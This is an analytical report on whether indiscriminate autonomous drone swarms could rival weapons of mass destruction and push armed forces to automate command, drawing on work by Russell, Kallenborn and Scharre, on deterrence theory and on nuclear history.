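# When would indiscriminate autonomous weapons swarms give a decisive advantage comparable to weapons of mass destruction?

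## What the claim says and how to test it

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have owned simple ones for decades. Since the mid-2010s some researchers have argued that a swarm of thousands or even millions of small armed drones, released by an attacker who doesn't care whom they kill, would rank with nuclear, chemical and biological arms as a weapon of mass destruction (WMD). This view can lead to a second claim, that armed forces would lose their usual reason for keeping people in command if such swarms decided wars and people were too slow or too few to direct them.

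The second claim depends on what "decided" means. Most of the argument so far has been about how many people a swarm could kill, which is a separate question.

### Where the claim comes from

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the argument its basic form. In *Robots in war*, Russell (2016) argued that the danger comes from the number of weapons rather than how well they fight. A million Kalashnikov rifles can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need something like a whole state behind them. But a few people could acquire and program a million autonomous weapons. Russell expected this to shift power away from states and towards terrorists and criminal groups. He made the same point to Breaking Defense, a military news site, saying that tanks, at around $9 million each, are an expensive way to flatten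 a city and that he worried about cheap ways.

In 2017 Russell turned the argument into a short film, *Slaughterbots*, with money from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on dangerous technologies. It shows tiny drones that recognise faces and kill with small explosive charges. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, debated the film's realism with Russell and his co-authors in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). Russell told Crowder (2017), who interviewed him for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that he wanted to show how autonomous weapons become WMD "because you can launch as many as you want". He said that someone with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, who were then still better at the job, but that this is impossible with tens of thousands of drones. He thought the claim applied much less to submarine warfare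 or air combat.

Zachary Kallenborn, a consultant on drones and WMD, took up Russell's remark as a question in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for the US Air Force. He concluded that one kind of swarm, armed and fully autonomous, is a WMD, but judged it a poor strategic deterrent.

The idea returned in July 2026, after four years of drone warfare in Ukraine, when Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argued that indiscriminate swarms could arrive before militarily refined ones. They need far less autonomy because they only have to find human beings, whereas battlefield drones have to tell enemies from friends, see through decoys and damage hard targets. Choussat also expected indiscriminate swarms to be most useful to rogue states seeking a deterrent, and only marginally useful to the United States and China. On this version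 of the claim, the swarms would leave the balance between nuclear powers roughly where it was, so they would not give one of those powers a decisive advantage over another.

### Autonomous weapons, swarms and massed drones

This section's opening definition of an autonomous weapon follows the US Defense Department's wording, which Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the standard view. Governments have moved towards a similar definition. By December 2025, the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had a provisional text, *Rolling text* (2025), which distinguishes such weapons by their ability to identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN (2026) transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)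 put the number of agreeing states at 128.

Lundgren and Wood object that both definitions are very broad. Landmines fit the American one, and so do missile-interception systems that have been in service for decades. The UN group's final wording adds that the weapon can engage a target in a way that causes loss of life, but this hardly narrows the definition, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people. The breadth is not a problem here as long as readers don't take "autonomous" to mean "clever" or "uncontrollable".

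A swarm is a set of many uncrewed weapons that share information and adjust to one another in pursuit of one objective. In a massed drone attack, the attacker sends many drones at once, each with its own pilot or preset route, and the drones do not coordinate. Kallenborn makes the same distinction. People have to fly each massed drone or plan its route, so human attention limits how complex the attack can be. Human attention limits a swarm less, but a swarm needs software that is much harder to build, and it depends on communication between its members. A weapon is indiscriminate if it attacks without distinguishing soldiers from civilians, either by design or because it cannot tell them apart. Neither swarms nor massed drones have to be indiscriminate, and an operator can approve every target a swarm attacks.

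News reports often use "swarm" for any large drone attack, so an attack reported as a swarm may not be evidence about swarming. On 9 July 2025 Russia sent 728 drones and 13 missiles against Ukraine, by the count in CSIS's *The New Salvo War*. Such attacks use massed drones, mainly the Shahed, a one-way attack drone whose operators load its route before launch, as Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's chief of electronic and cyber warfare, told Rozouvan (2026), in *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*, that Russia can launch many drones but has not achieved swarming, and that swarming software "is not combat proven yet".

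That last remark is debatable. In the abstract of a later chapter, *Swarming Drones*, Kallenborn says Israel was the first to use a swarm in combat, in May 2021. A Ukrainian officer cited in Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* said his unit had used coordinating software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times in a year. But most of those missions involved three drones, the largest involved eight, and tests had reached 25. Part of the disagreement is over the definition of a swarm. Pavlenko uses "swarming" only for coordinated strikes with no operator involved. Swarmer's chief executive, as Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports, defines a swarm as a group with no leader in which every drone has the same information as all the others. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* takes a middle position, that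 swarms have worked in live-fire trials but nobody has used them on a meaningful scale in Ukraine.

So only small swarms have been used in combat. The large drone attacks, which were not swarms, can still show how many drones a country can build and launch, how many reach their targets, and whether bombardment makes a government give in, but not what thousands of drones would do if they chose their own victims and coordinated during the attack. Using these attacks to predict what a swarm would do could underestimate or overestimate it. Pavlenko noted that Russian drones launched in their hundreds do not arrive together, which gives the defenders time to react, and a working swarm might fix that. A swarm might also fail in ways that drones flying simple preset routes do not. The difference between massed drones and swarms is also shrinking. RBC-Ukraine's *Expert reveals Russia's new 'smart'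 drone swarm tactics in attacks* (2026) describes Russian drones with radio links that let them change route in flight.

### Kallenborn's case for calling swarms WMD

Kallenborn thought no existing definition of WMD could settle the question, so he asked why governments set these weapons apart. He found three reasons. WMD do far more harm than other weapons. They raise moral objections, because nobody can reliably keep their effects away from civilians. And they harm people by unusual means, such as disease, asphyxiation and radiation.

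He argued that a swarm could meet any death threshold for "mass destruction" because an attacker can add drones until the swarm passes it. He conceded that swarms are less lethal than traditional WMD, that no true swarm had yet caused measurable harm, and that the software to coordinate very large numbers of drones remained the main limit.

Taken alone, this argument proves too much, because enough artillery shells would also pass any threshold. Kallenborn's example of 10,000 drones, each with large bombs and missiles, is more or less an enormous air force. The argument gets its force from Russell's point that autonomous drones, unlike guns and bombers, might not need crews in proportion to their numbers. But software that replaces the pilot does not replace the drivers, engineers, and specialists in communications and bomb assembly who, RUSI points out, support each drone operator in Ukraine.

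The argument about civilians is that a person cannot direct every attack in a huge swarm, so the swarm has to choose its own targets. To choose lawfully, it would have to tell a rifle from a rake, a farmer who owns a rifle from a soldier, and a wounded soldier from one who is still fighting. Kallenborn judged that machines could not do this. He added that mobility increases the danger. A South Korean gun turret on the border with North Korea can pick its own targets, but it stays in a strip of land with almost no civilians, whereas a drone can fly into a town. *In Defense of 'WMD'*, his War on the Rocks article from a few months later, raised the further danger that one drone's mistake can spread to the rest of the swarm.

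The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued the opposite, that a machine might one day discriminate better than a person because it feels neither fear nor anger and, being expendable, can hold its fire. Kallenborn allowed that this could happen, so his study supports only the claim that fully autonomous swarms will be indiscriminate in the near term. In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he called them "inherently" indiscriminate, which is a stronger claim than the study justifies. The near-term claim has held up so far. Six years later, Choussat still wrote that only people could tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy.

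Swarms do not qualify as WMDs by their means of harm, because they kill with explosives and bullets, as other weapons do. Kallenborn's verdict therefore rests on two of his three reasons, and the second holds only while swarms cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants. If better software solved that problem, the same swarm would apparently cease to be a WMD, although its owner could still order it to kill everyone in a district. The owner's choice matters more to a judgement about strategy than the limits of the software.

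### The dispute over the term

An old dispute about what WMD means underlies this. Kallenborn cites the scholar Seth Carus's count of 20 definitions within the US government alone, and sorts them into two classes. A definition by type lists specific weapons, usually nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological. It is easy to apply, but it excludes swarms however many people they kill. A definition by effect covers any weapon that can kill or destroy on a very large scale. It leaves room for new inventions, but it is too broad, since it also covers big conventional bombs, the airliners of 11 September 2001 and perhaps even a chemical plant that terrorists might attack. TIME's *Apocalypse, Up-to-Date* reported an even broader early proposal by Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser at the UN, to cover any invention able to destroy life and property on the scale of a plague, flood, famine or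 earthquake.

The UN's definition combines the two approaches. It lists atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, then adds any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to theirs. Kallenborn dates the definition to 1946, but UN records point to 1948. General Assembly resolution 48/61 refers to the definition "adopted by the United Nations in 1948" and cites the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments' *Resolutions adopted by the Commission at its 13th meeting* (1948), which records decisions from 12 August of that year. The earlier date may reflect the General Assembly's 1946 call to eliminate weapons "adaptable to mass destruction", which it did not define. The General Assembly repeated the 1948 definition in a 1977 resolution, and Opinio Juris' *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) uses that later text to argue that swarms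 of thousands virtually amount to WMD.

Whether swarms qualify as weapons of mass destruction depends on which listed weapon they are compared with. A swarm would have to be far more destructive to match an atomic bomb than to match a chemical attack. Kallenborn objects that the comparison with chemical and biological weapons sets no minimum, since an assassin once killed one man with a ricin pellet, and by that standard a handgun would count. This is an ungenerous reading of a clause about mass destruction, but he is right that the text sets no threshold. He ranks swarms alongside chemical weapons, some biological weapons and possibly the smallest nuclear weapons, far below a bomb that can destroy a city. The United States has been unwilling to add anything to the list. In 2008 it cast the only vote against a General Assembly resolution on new types of WMD and said that none had appeared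 since 1948, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

Calling swarms WMD has practical consequences. Two treaties ban states from placing WMD on the seabed or in outer space but don't define the term precisely, so they would cover swarms if swarms qualified. The label may also shift public opinion. Kallenborn cites a 2012 *Washington Post* poll in which 17 percent of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, rising to 63 percent if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. He uses it to answer critics who say the phrase "WMD" misled the public before the 2003 Iraq war by lumping chemical weapons with nuclear ones. The poll shows that chemical weapons alarm people even without the WMD label, but it provides little evidence of how they would react to drones, which carry no comparable stigma.

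Whether a swarm meets the UN definition of a weapon of mass destruction does not determine whether it could win a war.

### Deterrence and the disarming strike

In deterrence theory, deterrence by punishment prevents an attack by threatening unacceptable harm in return. During the Cold War, the United States discouraged a Soviet invasion of Western Europe partly by threatening nuclear retaliation. Deterrence by denial prevents an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. If Taiwan could sink an invasion fleet before it landed, China would have less reason to send one. An indiscriminate swarm aimed at cities would deter by punishment, while drones that stop an army would deter by denial and could do so without killing civilians.

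A disarming strike is a first attack meant to destroy the other side's means of retaliation. The nearest recent example is Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of 2025, in which, by RUSI's account, 117 partly autonomous drones struck Russian strategic bombers. It was only a partial disarming strike because it did not target Russia's nuclear missiles on land and at sea. A second-strike force consists of weapons that would survive a first attack and could retaliate. Submarines with nuclear missiles are the standard example because they are hard to find, though Kallenborn mentions a possible risk to sea-based nuclear forces from drone swarms.

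A swarm that could find and destroy a country's second-strike force would change the strategic balance even if it killed few people. An attacker that used a swarm to kill a city's inhabitants would risk nuclear retaliation if the country's nuclear-armed submarines were still at sea.

### Three decisions a machine might take

"Handing war over to machines" can mean at least three things. A machine might decide which target to hit. It might decide how to run an operation, including where to send forces, in what order, and when to hold some back. Russell had this in mind when he compared an autonomous weapon to chess software, which chooses the moves after a player tells it to win. Or a machine might decide whether to launch or stop an attack. Russell's fear of a military "flash crash" is about this third kind of decision. In finance, a flash crash can happen when trading programs react to one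 another and collapse a market in minutes. The military equivalent would be an accidental war.

In this report, automating command means letting machines make decisions about operations and about launching or stopping attacks. Choosing individual targets does not count, because machines have long done that without replacing commanders. A landmine, for example, "selects" whoever steps on it but makes no other decisions. With the Ukrainian software, by contrast, a person sets the target and the program works out how the drones will attack it together.

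A swarm could therefore kill on a vast scale with humans still in command. The drones pick the victims, but a general still decides to attack and orders the release. If the drones cannot be called back, however, the general can no longer stop the attack once they are launched.

### The tests

In this report, a decisive advantage lets one side disarm, defeat or compel the other, with losses it accepts, before the other can adapt or retaliate in kind. A high death toll alone does not meet that standard, because killing civilians leaves the enemy's army and missiles intact. Such killing might break a government's will, which Kallenborn lists among the reasons for targeting cities, but it might equally harden that will or provoke retaliation. Gas caused more than 1.3 million casualties and about 90,000 deaths in the First World War, by the figures Kallenborn uses. Both sides had it and found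 ways to protect their troops, and it did not decide the war.

The claim therefore has to pass several tests, given in this order because the second, third and fourth each build on the one before.

1. Scale of killing. Could a swarm kill as many people as the weapons on the UN's list, on evidence better than the number of drones multiplied by one death each?
2. Penetration of defences. How many drones would get through, and could an attacker afford enough of them to reach saturation, the point at which more weapons arrive than a defence can engage?
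3. Decisive result. Would the drones that got through disarm, defeat or compel the enemy before it adapted or struck back?
4. Value as a deterrent. Would the threat of a swarm restrain an opponent as nuclear weapons do, or only as far as chemical weapons have?
5. Pressure on command. Would swarms push armed forces to let machines run operations and start or stop attacks? This could happen even if the claim failed every earlier test, because a force might automate command simply to keep up with an enemy's drones.

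## Why armed forces keep people in command, and how swarms could change that

Countries have had air and missile defences that can fire without a human decision since at least the 1980s. On a US Navy warship, the crew can switch on an automatic mode when missiles may arrive too fast, or from too many directions, for people to respond. Armed forces have seldom used these modes in war, according to Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that official policy doesn't require people to stay in control, but senior American officers strongly believe they should, because machines sometimes get things wrong.

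### The ordinary case against automating command

The most obvious worry is friendly fire. A soldier who mistakes an ally for an enemy usually does limited harm before somebody steps in, but a program can make the same mistake with every weapon it controls before anyone can react. *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer, 2016) argued that this gives armed forces a self-interested reason to keep a person in the decision chain as a fail-safe.

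Human control doesn't always work as a fail-safe. Early in the 2003 Iraq War, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) recounts that the crews had the final say on firing but trusted a false signal from their automated radar. US Army investigators found that automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine that is usually right, had contributed, and described a culture of "trusting the system without question". So a force can automate a decision in practice even when a person still has to approve it.

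Machines also fail in situations their designers didn't foresee. In 2007 a software fault made eight F-22 fighters lose navigation and some communications as they crossed the International Date Line. Scharre gave the example of a common order to use force in self-defense but not start a war. A human officer can act sensibly on that order even without knowing exactly what it means, which might matter a great deal in something like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

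This part of the case is the most dated, because Horowitz and colleagues wrote mainly about software that follows hand-written rules. Rodriguez suggested to Scharre that a modern language model might reason its way through a false alarm. Scharre agreed that it might, but asked how reliably. Carmakers can test a self-driving car on real roads and count the crashes, but nobody has real examples of a surprise nuclear attack to train or test a system on. A more capable model wouldn't solve that problem. People lack these examples too, so the problem is a reason not to trust either people or models very far.

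Escalation is a different kind of error, because it can happen even when each machine works as its makers intended. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagined two swarms deployed close together during a crisis. Each has to react to signs of attack within a split second, because it may be destroyed if it waits. A malfunction, an odd manoeuvre or sun glint mistaken for a rocket flame could trigger one swarm, and the other would respond. The two sides cannot test beforehand how their swarms will interact. Altmann and Sauer pointed to two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon, which reacted to each other in April 2011 until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually intervened. The stock-market "flash crash" of May 2010 did more harm, but an authority could suspend trading,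 and rival armies have no such authority over them. They added that this kind of escalation requires autonomous weapons on both sides.

Governments also want to be able to stop an attack they have started. Scharre objects that nobody can pause a very fast war, and a leader who cannot halt an attack cannot bargain over halting it. For some rulers, however, political control is a reason to automate. Horowitz and colleagues note that a regime that fears a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can control them. A dictator may well prefer to rely on software because officers sometimes refuse orders.

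Some of the reluctance may be distrust of machines. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred a human forecaster even after watching an algorithm do better. They also cite a survey in which soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground preferred aircraft with a pilot on board, apparently because the pilot shared the risk. Other military personnel dispute that survey and say troops are learning to trust drones. Such distrust tends to fade with use, so it is a weaker barrier than the fear of friendly fire.

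### What automation offers in return

A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link, which the enemy can jam or take over. The signal may also reveal where the drone is, and every command arrives after a delay. As Sauer points out, a drone that needs no link avoids these problems, and avoiding the delay matters most when one machine is fighting another.

Large numbers are a more direct challenge to human command. Armies have squads, companies and battalions because one person cannot give orders to 10,000 others. Scharre thinks the greatest change from swarms would be in command, rather than in the drones themselves, because software could direct 10,000 drones as a single unit. He compared the task to a football match with 100 players on each side and 50 balls, which no human team could organise in the usual way. If he is right, a swarm would take over much of what majors and colonels do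 now, such as deciding which forces go where and when, but it would not decide whether to go to war.

These gains depend on what an enemy has. Sauer reports that in March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said his country would not let machines make lethal decisions, except where events move too fast for people to react, as in cyber warfare. Work added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how best to compete. Scharre quotes a blunter version, in which Work asked what America would do if its rivals went "to Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster.

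### Battlefield singularity and flash war

Some Chinese scholars think this competition might end in a "battlefield singularity", in which fighting moves faster than people can make decisions and they have to leave the loop altogether. Machines already fight on their own in one narrow area, missile defence. Scharre expects that area to widen over several decades until thousands of drones on each side react to one another along a whole front. People would be able to change the general instructions but not to intervene in the fighting. He fears that this could produce a "flash war", the same danger as Russell's military flash crash, in which machines escalate a conflict faster than people can restrain them.

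Scharre himself thought there were limits to how fast such a war could go, because missiles and aircraft take time to fly. He expected an exchange of missiles to last hours and a ground invasion at least days. He thought a conflict could unfold in minutes only in cyberspace, and guessed that anything like a battlefield singularity was 30 or 40 years away. AI has advanced quickly since then, so it may come sooner. But better software does little to make a drone fly faster, and a leader who has hours to decide doesn't need to leave the decision to a machine.

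Another objection is that two countries could fight a whole war by accident only if machines had authority far above the level of the drone, up to the command of all forces in a region (the theatre). Drones permitted only to defend themselves might wreck one another over a border and then stop, because no machine above them could order the army to advance. Governments can set the posture of their machines, as they already do with soldiers, and a country can accept compensation for lost drones more easily than for lost lives. On this view, a flash war becomes a danger only after armed forces have automated command, so the risk of one does not show that they will automate it.

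The objection applies less to skirmishes than to wars. Altmann and Sauer's scenario requires only weapons that are allowed to return fire on their own. People would decide what happened next, but they would learn within minutes that the two swarms were destroying each other and might take it for the start of an invasion. *‘Skynet’ Revisited* (Klare, 2020) describes fully automated escalation, in which each country's command system mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack and orders precautions of its own, until one side launches. This would require automated command on both sides. Competition might push countries to adopt it, as it pushed one high-speed trading firm after another to hand decisions to algorithms.

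### The special case of an indiscriminate swarm

Indiscriminate swarms would, according to one argument, push states to stop keeping people in command. Machines are poor at telling soldiers from civilians, so an army that wants to spare civilians keeps people to do it. An attacker who doesn't care whom the drones kill doesn't need people for this task, which removes one drawback of automation. If such swarms could also decide wars, a state that kept people in command would fight more slowly and risk total defeat, so it would automate rather than accept that risk.

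An inequality makes it easier to see which steps hold. A government automates command when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost of error:

Δp × V > T + L + F + S

Here Δp is how much automating command raises the chance of winning, and V is how much more the government values victory than defeat. Each term on the right is the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would do to the government. T stands for hitting the wrong targets, L for a wrongful launch, F for attacks on the government's own side, and S for being unable to stop.

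For an owner willing to kill civilians, T falls almost to zero. The others remain, and some probably rise. L rises because an accidental massacre is much more likely to bring retaliation than a mistaken shot at a radar. F may rise too, because a drone that attacks any human will attack its owner's troops if it meets them. S rises if nobody can recall the drones.

On the left side, a decisive weapon raises V, since defeat by it would be terrible, but it may not raise Δp. If the swarm wins whether a general or a program gives the order, automating command adds nothing to the chance of winning. In a made-up example where V is 1,000 and the harm from errors is 20, automating command is worthwhile if it raises the chance of winning by more than two percentage points. If defeat becomes five times worse, the threshold drops to 0.4 points. But if the same weapon also makes errors five times worse,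 the threshold returns to two points.

The advantage of automating command therefore depends on whether a faster order would change the outcome. An attack on a city's population takes one decision, and a leader could spend a week on it. Speed would help if the enemy might destroy the swarm on the ground or kill the leader before the order went out, or if the fighting after launch changed too quickly for people to direct. A weapon being indiscriminate doesn't create any of these conditions. An attacker who is indifferent to civilians can more easily let machines pick the victims, but people can still command the attack.

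### When restraint holds between two rivals

Each government's best choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do, which the discussion so far has left out. A simple table with invented numbers shows how. Each entry is the payoff to one of two identical states, and the outcome when both keep people in command counts as zero. A state that automates alone loses 4 from expected errors. If both automate, each loses 6, because their systems can trigger each other, as Altmann and Sauer describe, and neither gains an advantage over the other. The rows differ in how much advantage a state gains by automating alone. In each row the restrained state loses more than the automated one gains, on the assumption that governments fear defeat more than they value victory.

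| Advantage from automating alone | Both keep people in command | Only this state automates | Only the rival automates | Both automate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (gain 1, rival loses 3) | 0 | −3 | −3 | −6 | Restraint is stable |
| Moderate (gain 3, rival loses 8) | 0 | −1 | −8 | −6 | Restraint needs assurance |
| Decisive (gain 7, rival loses 10) | 0 | +3 | −10 | −6 | Each automates whatever the other does |

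If automation gives only a small advantage, a state does better to keep people in command whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 0 instead of −3 if the rival also keeps people in command, and −3 instead of −6 if the rival automates. This restraint therefore doesn't depend on inspectors checking what the rival does. Scharre compares it to the case of biological weapons, which the United States has renounced and would not want even if others had secret programmes, because they could harm the side that used them.

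If automating gives a moderate advantage, neither state wants to go first, since 0 is better than −1, but each would follow the other, since −6 is better than −8. Either mutual restraint or mutual automation can therefore last, depending on how much the states trust each other. If p is the chance that the rival has automated, keeping people in command is worth −8p on average and automating is worth −1 − 5p, so restraint is better as long as p is below one third. A government that thought the chance was higher could automate even if its rival had not.

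States would find it hard to assure each other that people remain in command of their weapons, because autonomy depends on software. Altmann and Sauer point out that a remotely piloted weapon and an autonomous one can look the same from outside, that no state would open its weapons' code to inspectors, and that engineers could change the code back minutes after an inspection. They suggested that weapons keep secure records of the data that pass between machine and operator, which an international body could examine after a suspected breach. This would reveal a violation only after the attack, which would be little help if the attack was decisive. Looser agreements have precedents. CNAS (2021) cites the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, one of the measures the United States and the Soviet Union took to try to avoid miscalculation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*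 proposes a similar agreement on autonomous systems, and cites the November 2024 understanding between presidents Biden and Xi that people should control nuclear weapons.

In the bottom row, each state automates regardless of what the other does, and both end up at −6 when they could have had 0. The claim about swarms depends on the conditions in this row. The large advantage must come from automating command, not merely from owning a swarm, and the loss from error must stay modest. If an automated error caused a loss of 20 in every case, a state with the same decisive advantage would end up at −13 if it automated alone, and both states would end up at −20 if both automated. Restraint would again be the better choice regardless of what the other state did.

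### What nuclear weapons did to human control

Despite their destructive power, nuclear weapons mostly discouraged armed forces from automating command. Nuclear forces face what specialists call the always/never dilemma, because their weapons must always fire on a valid order and never fire without one. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied nuclear accidents, thought it effectively impossible to meet both demands, since a safeguard against accidental launch can also hinder an authorised one.

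The nuclear powers automated much of the work surrounding a launch, but people kept the decision to fire. Computers warn of incoming missiles and pass on orders, and after the Cold War both the United States and Russia could reportedly re-aim their entire missile arsenals within ten seconds. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, suggested that attacks had become so fast that the United States might need a system that could detect an attack and direct the response by itself. Klare reports that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan said the country did not need one, although he ran the Pentagon's AI centre and called himself as strong a proponent of military AI as anyone could find.

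People usually argue for this restraint with the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. One night in September 1983, a new satellite system reported, with its highest level of confidence, that five American missiles were coming. Petrov knew that new systems often fail. He also thought it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and when he called the ground radar stations, they had detected nothing. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected off clouds. The story shows that a person can use knowledge the system lacks, but it is also rather alarming, because Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50.

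He also had time to make a telephone call. Altmann and Sauer say the same of other Cold War false alarms, one of which began when somebody accidentally loaded a training tape into the warning system. People had time to check because bombers took hours to arrive and missiles took 10 to 30 minutes. Two swarms facing each other across a border would not leave enough time to check.

Keeping the decision with people also didn't prevent software from misleading them. Around the same time, the KGB had a computer program, VRYAN, that was meant to tell Soviet leaders when the United States was close to decisive military superiority, so that they could strike first. No machine had authority to launch anything. But intelligence officers tended to feed VRYAN reports that matched what their leaders already believed, and Horowitz and colleagues argue that its output then reinforced those beliefs, which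 made the leaders more frightened.

Perimeter, a Soviet "dead hand" system, is the partial exception to human control. Accounts of it differ, and some former officials say it never entered service. As Horowitz and colleagues describe it, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, it would check whether it could still reach the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker, who would send launch codes to the missiles. A person would therefore still make the final decision, though not the person who would normally make it.

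The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared decapitation, a first strike that kills the leadership. Former Soviet officers said the aim was to calm their own leaders, who would feel less pressure to fire on an uncertain warning if they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths. That would explain why the Soviet Union kept the system secret, which would make little sense if the aim were to threaten an enemy. A government that wanted to make such a threat would have trouble proving that its retaliation was automatic, because the automation is in software. Horowitz and colleagues compare this to tearing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken without being able to throw it out of the window.

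From this history, they expect states that are confident of surviving a first strike to gain little from automation and worry about accidents, while states that fear losing their second-strike forces will accept more risk. They see signs of this in China, where officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, and in Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed uncrewed torpedo that President Putin presented as an answer to American missile defences. The evidence is thin, because only Perimeter comes near to automating a launch decision and nothing suggests that Poseidon chooses its own targets. But the reasoning fits the inequality, since Δp is large for a leader who expects to die before giving an order.

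Nuclear history may still be too reassuring a guide to how armed forces would control swarms. Horowitz and colleagues expect states to accept more autonomy in conventional weapons than in nuclear ones, and most armed forces would probably classify a drone swarm as conventional. Nuclear weapons got exceptionally strict safeguards because people understood how much harm one mistake could do. Officers who thought of a swarm as a large number of small weapons might be less careful with it, even if it could kill as many people as a nuclear weapon.

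### Reasons not to build such a swarm at all

The pressure also depends on how many states would want such swarms, and states have several reasons not to want them. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) judged it unlikely in the near term that swarms could kill at least a million people across several regions of the world. That threshold is much higher than the UN's definition of a weapon of mass destruction requires, and the paper accepted that swarms could in principle cause mass casualties in cities. Its reasons for doubting that states would pursue swarms on a huge scale are still useful here.

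The physicist Anthony Aguirre has estimated that a drone attack with 100,000 casualties might cost $40 million, assuming each drone costs $100. An American B61 nuclear bomb costs about $4.9 million, not counting the aircraft that carries it, and estimates for a North Korean warhead run from $18 million to $53 million. A state that already has nuclear weapons would therefore save no money by using drones instead. The attraction of drones is that they are easier to obtain, because they need no uranium or plutonium.

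Production now looks like less of an obstacle than it once did. Maas and colleagues quote a 2019 forecast that buyers worldwide would purchase about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Russia used 728 drones in its attack on 9 July 2025, and three attacks of that size would exceed the forecast total. The forecasters presumably had larger, reusable aircraft in mind, but the comparison shows how quickly a government at war can change the scale of an industry, as Maas and colleagues warned.

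Other obstacles lie inside governments. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, commercial software firms and military buyers work differently, and a conspicuous early failure can put commanders off, especially with something as complex as a coordinated swarm. Campaigners and diplomats have also limited some weapons that once looked inevitable, such as blinding lasers. Most importantly, the strongest states already own weapons that are at least as destructive. Maas and colleagues expect armed forces to see swarms as an addition to existing deterrents, not a replacement. A nuclear power with swarms would still have its missiles, so it would have little reason to let a machine launch the swarm in a hurry.

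### When the pressure would reach command itself

One reason a government might let a machine decide is that it would have too little warning of an attack. Klare notes that some newer missiles, which can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, may arrive within five minutes of launch, and a swarm stationed close to its targets could leave even less time. The swarm's distance matters more here than its killing power, because a huge swarm that needed hours to arrive would give leaders longer to think than a Cold War missile did.

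A government also has a reason to automate, the same one that produced Perimeter, if it expects an attack to kill its leaders or destroy its weapons before it can use them. Altmann and Sauer thought small drones might give attackers new ways to kill political and military leaders, so swarms could increase this fear, but by being precise rather than indiscriminate. Horowitz and colleagues mention that, instead of automating, a frightened state might put its forces on higher alert, give officers in the field more authority, or plan to strike first. These responses are all dangerous, but they don't require a machine to decide.

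Fighting too fast for people to supervise would put pressure on a different part of command. When two swarms fight, the side that waits for human approval may lose its drones, so both sides have reason to let software run the engagement and perhaps the wider operation. They do not have the same reason to let software decide when to begin or end a war, unless the engagement could destroy something a government considers vital.

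These conditions are more likely to exist already in the states that would want an indiscriminate swarm to aim at a city's population. The swarm itself creates none of them. Choussat expected such swarms to appeal mainly to rogue states seeking a deterrent, and those states tend to have few weapons, exposed leaders and good reason to fear a first strike. Horowitz and colleagues' reasoning suggests they would also be the most willing to accept the risks of automatic retaliation. A major power facing such a state would have to worry about an accidental launch, but would gain little by automating its own command in response.

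## Testing the death toll: estimates and the record

Nobody has yet used a swarm to kill civilians on a large scale, so every figure for how many people one could kill is an estimate. Most multiply a number of drones by an assumed success rate. The war in Ukraine now provides real data to compare them with, though mainly from human-piloted drones attacking soldiers.

### What the estimates assume

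Aguirre's estimate of 100,000 deaths for $40 million comes to $400 per death. A post for the Future of Life Institute gives the reasoning. Mass production might bring the price of a small armed drone down to $100. Delivery would double that to $200, and if half the drones fail, each death costs $400. All three inputs are assumptions. The $100 is a guess about near-future manufacturing, and the post offers no evidence for the 50 percent success rate.

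The post compares this with a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on downtown San Francisco, which would kill an estimated 200,000 people. It puts the price of a warhead at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars and concludes that drones would be just as cost-effective. That conclusion depends heavily on the warhead's price. At $100 million, the strike would cost $500 per death, but at the $4.9 million that Maas and colleagues give for an American B61 bomb, it would cost about $25, not counting the aircraft. The post's argument about development costs is stronger, because a country without nuclear weapons would have to spend billions to build its first one.

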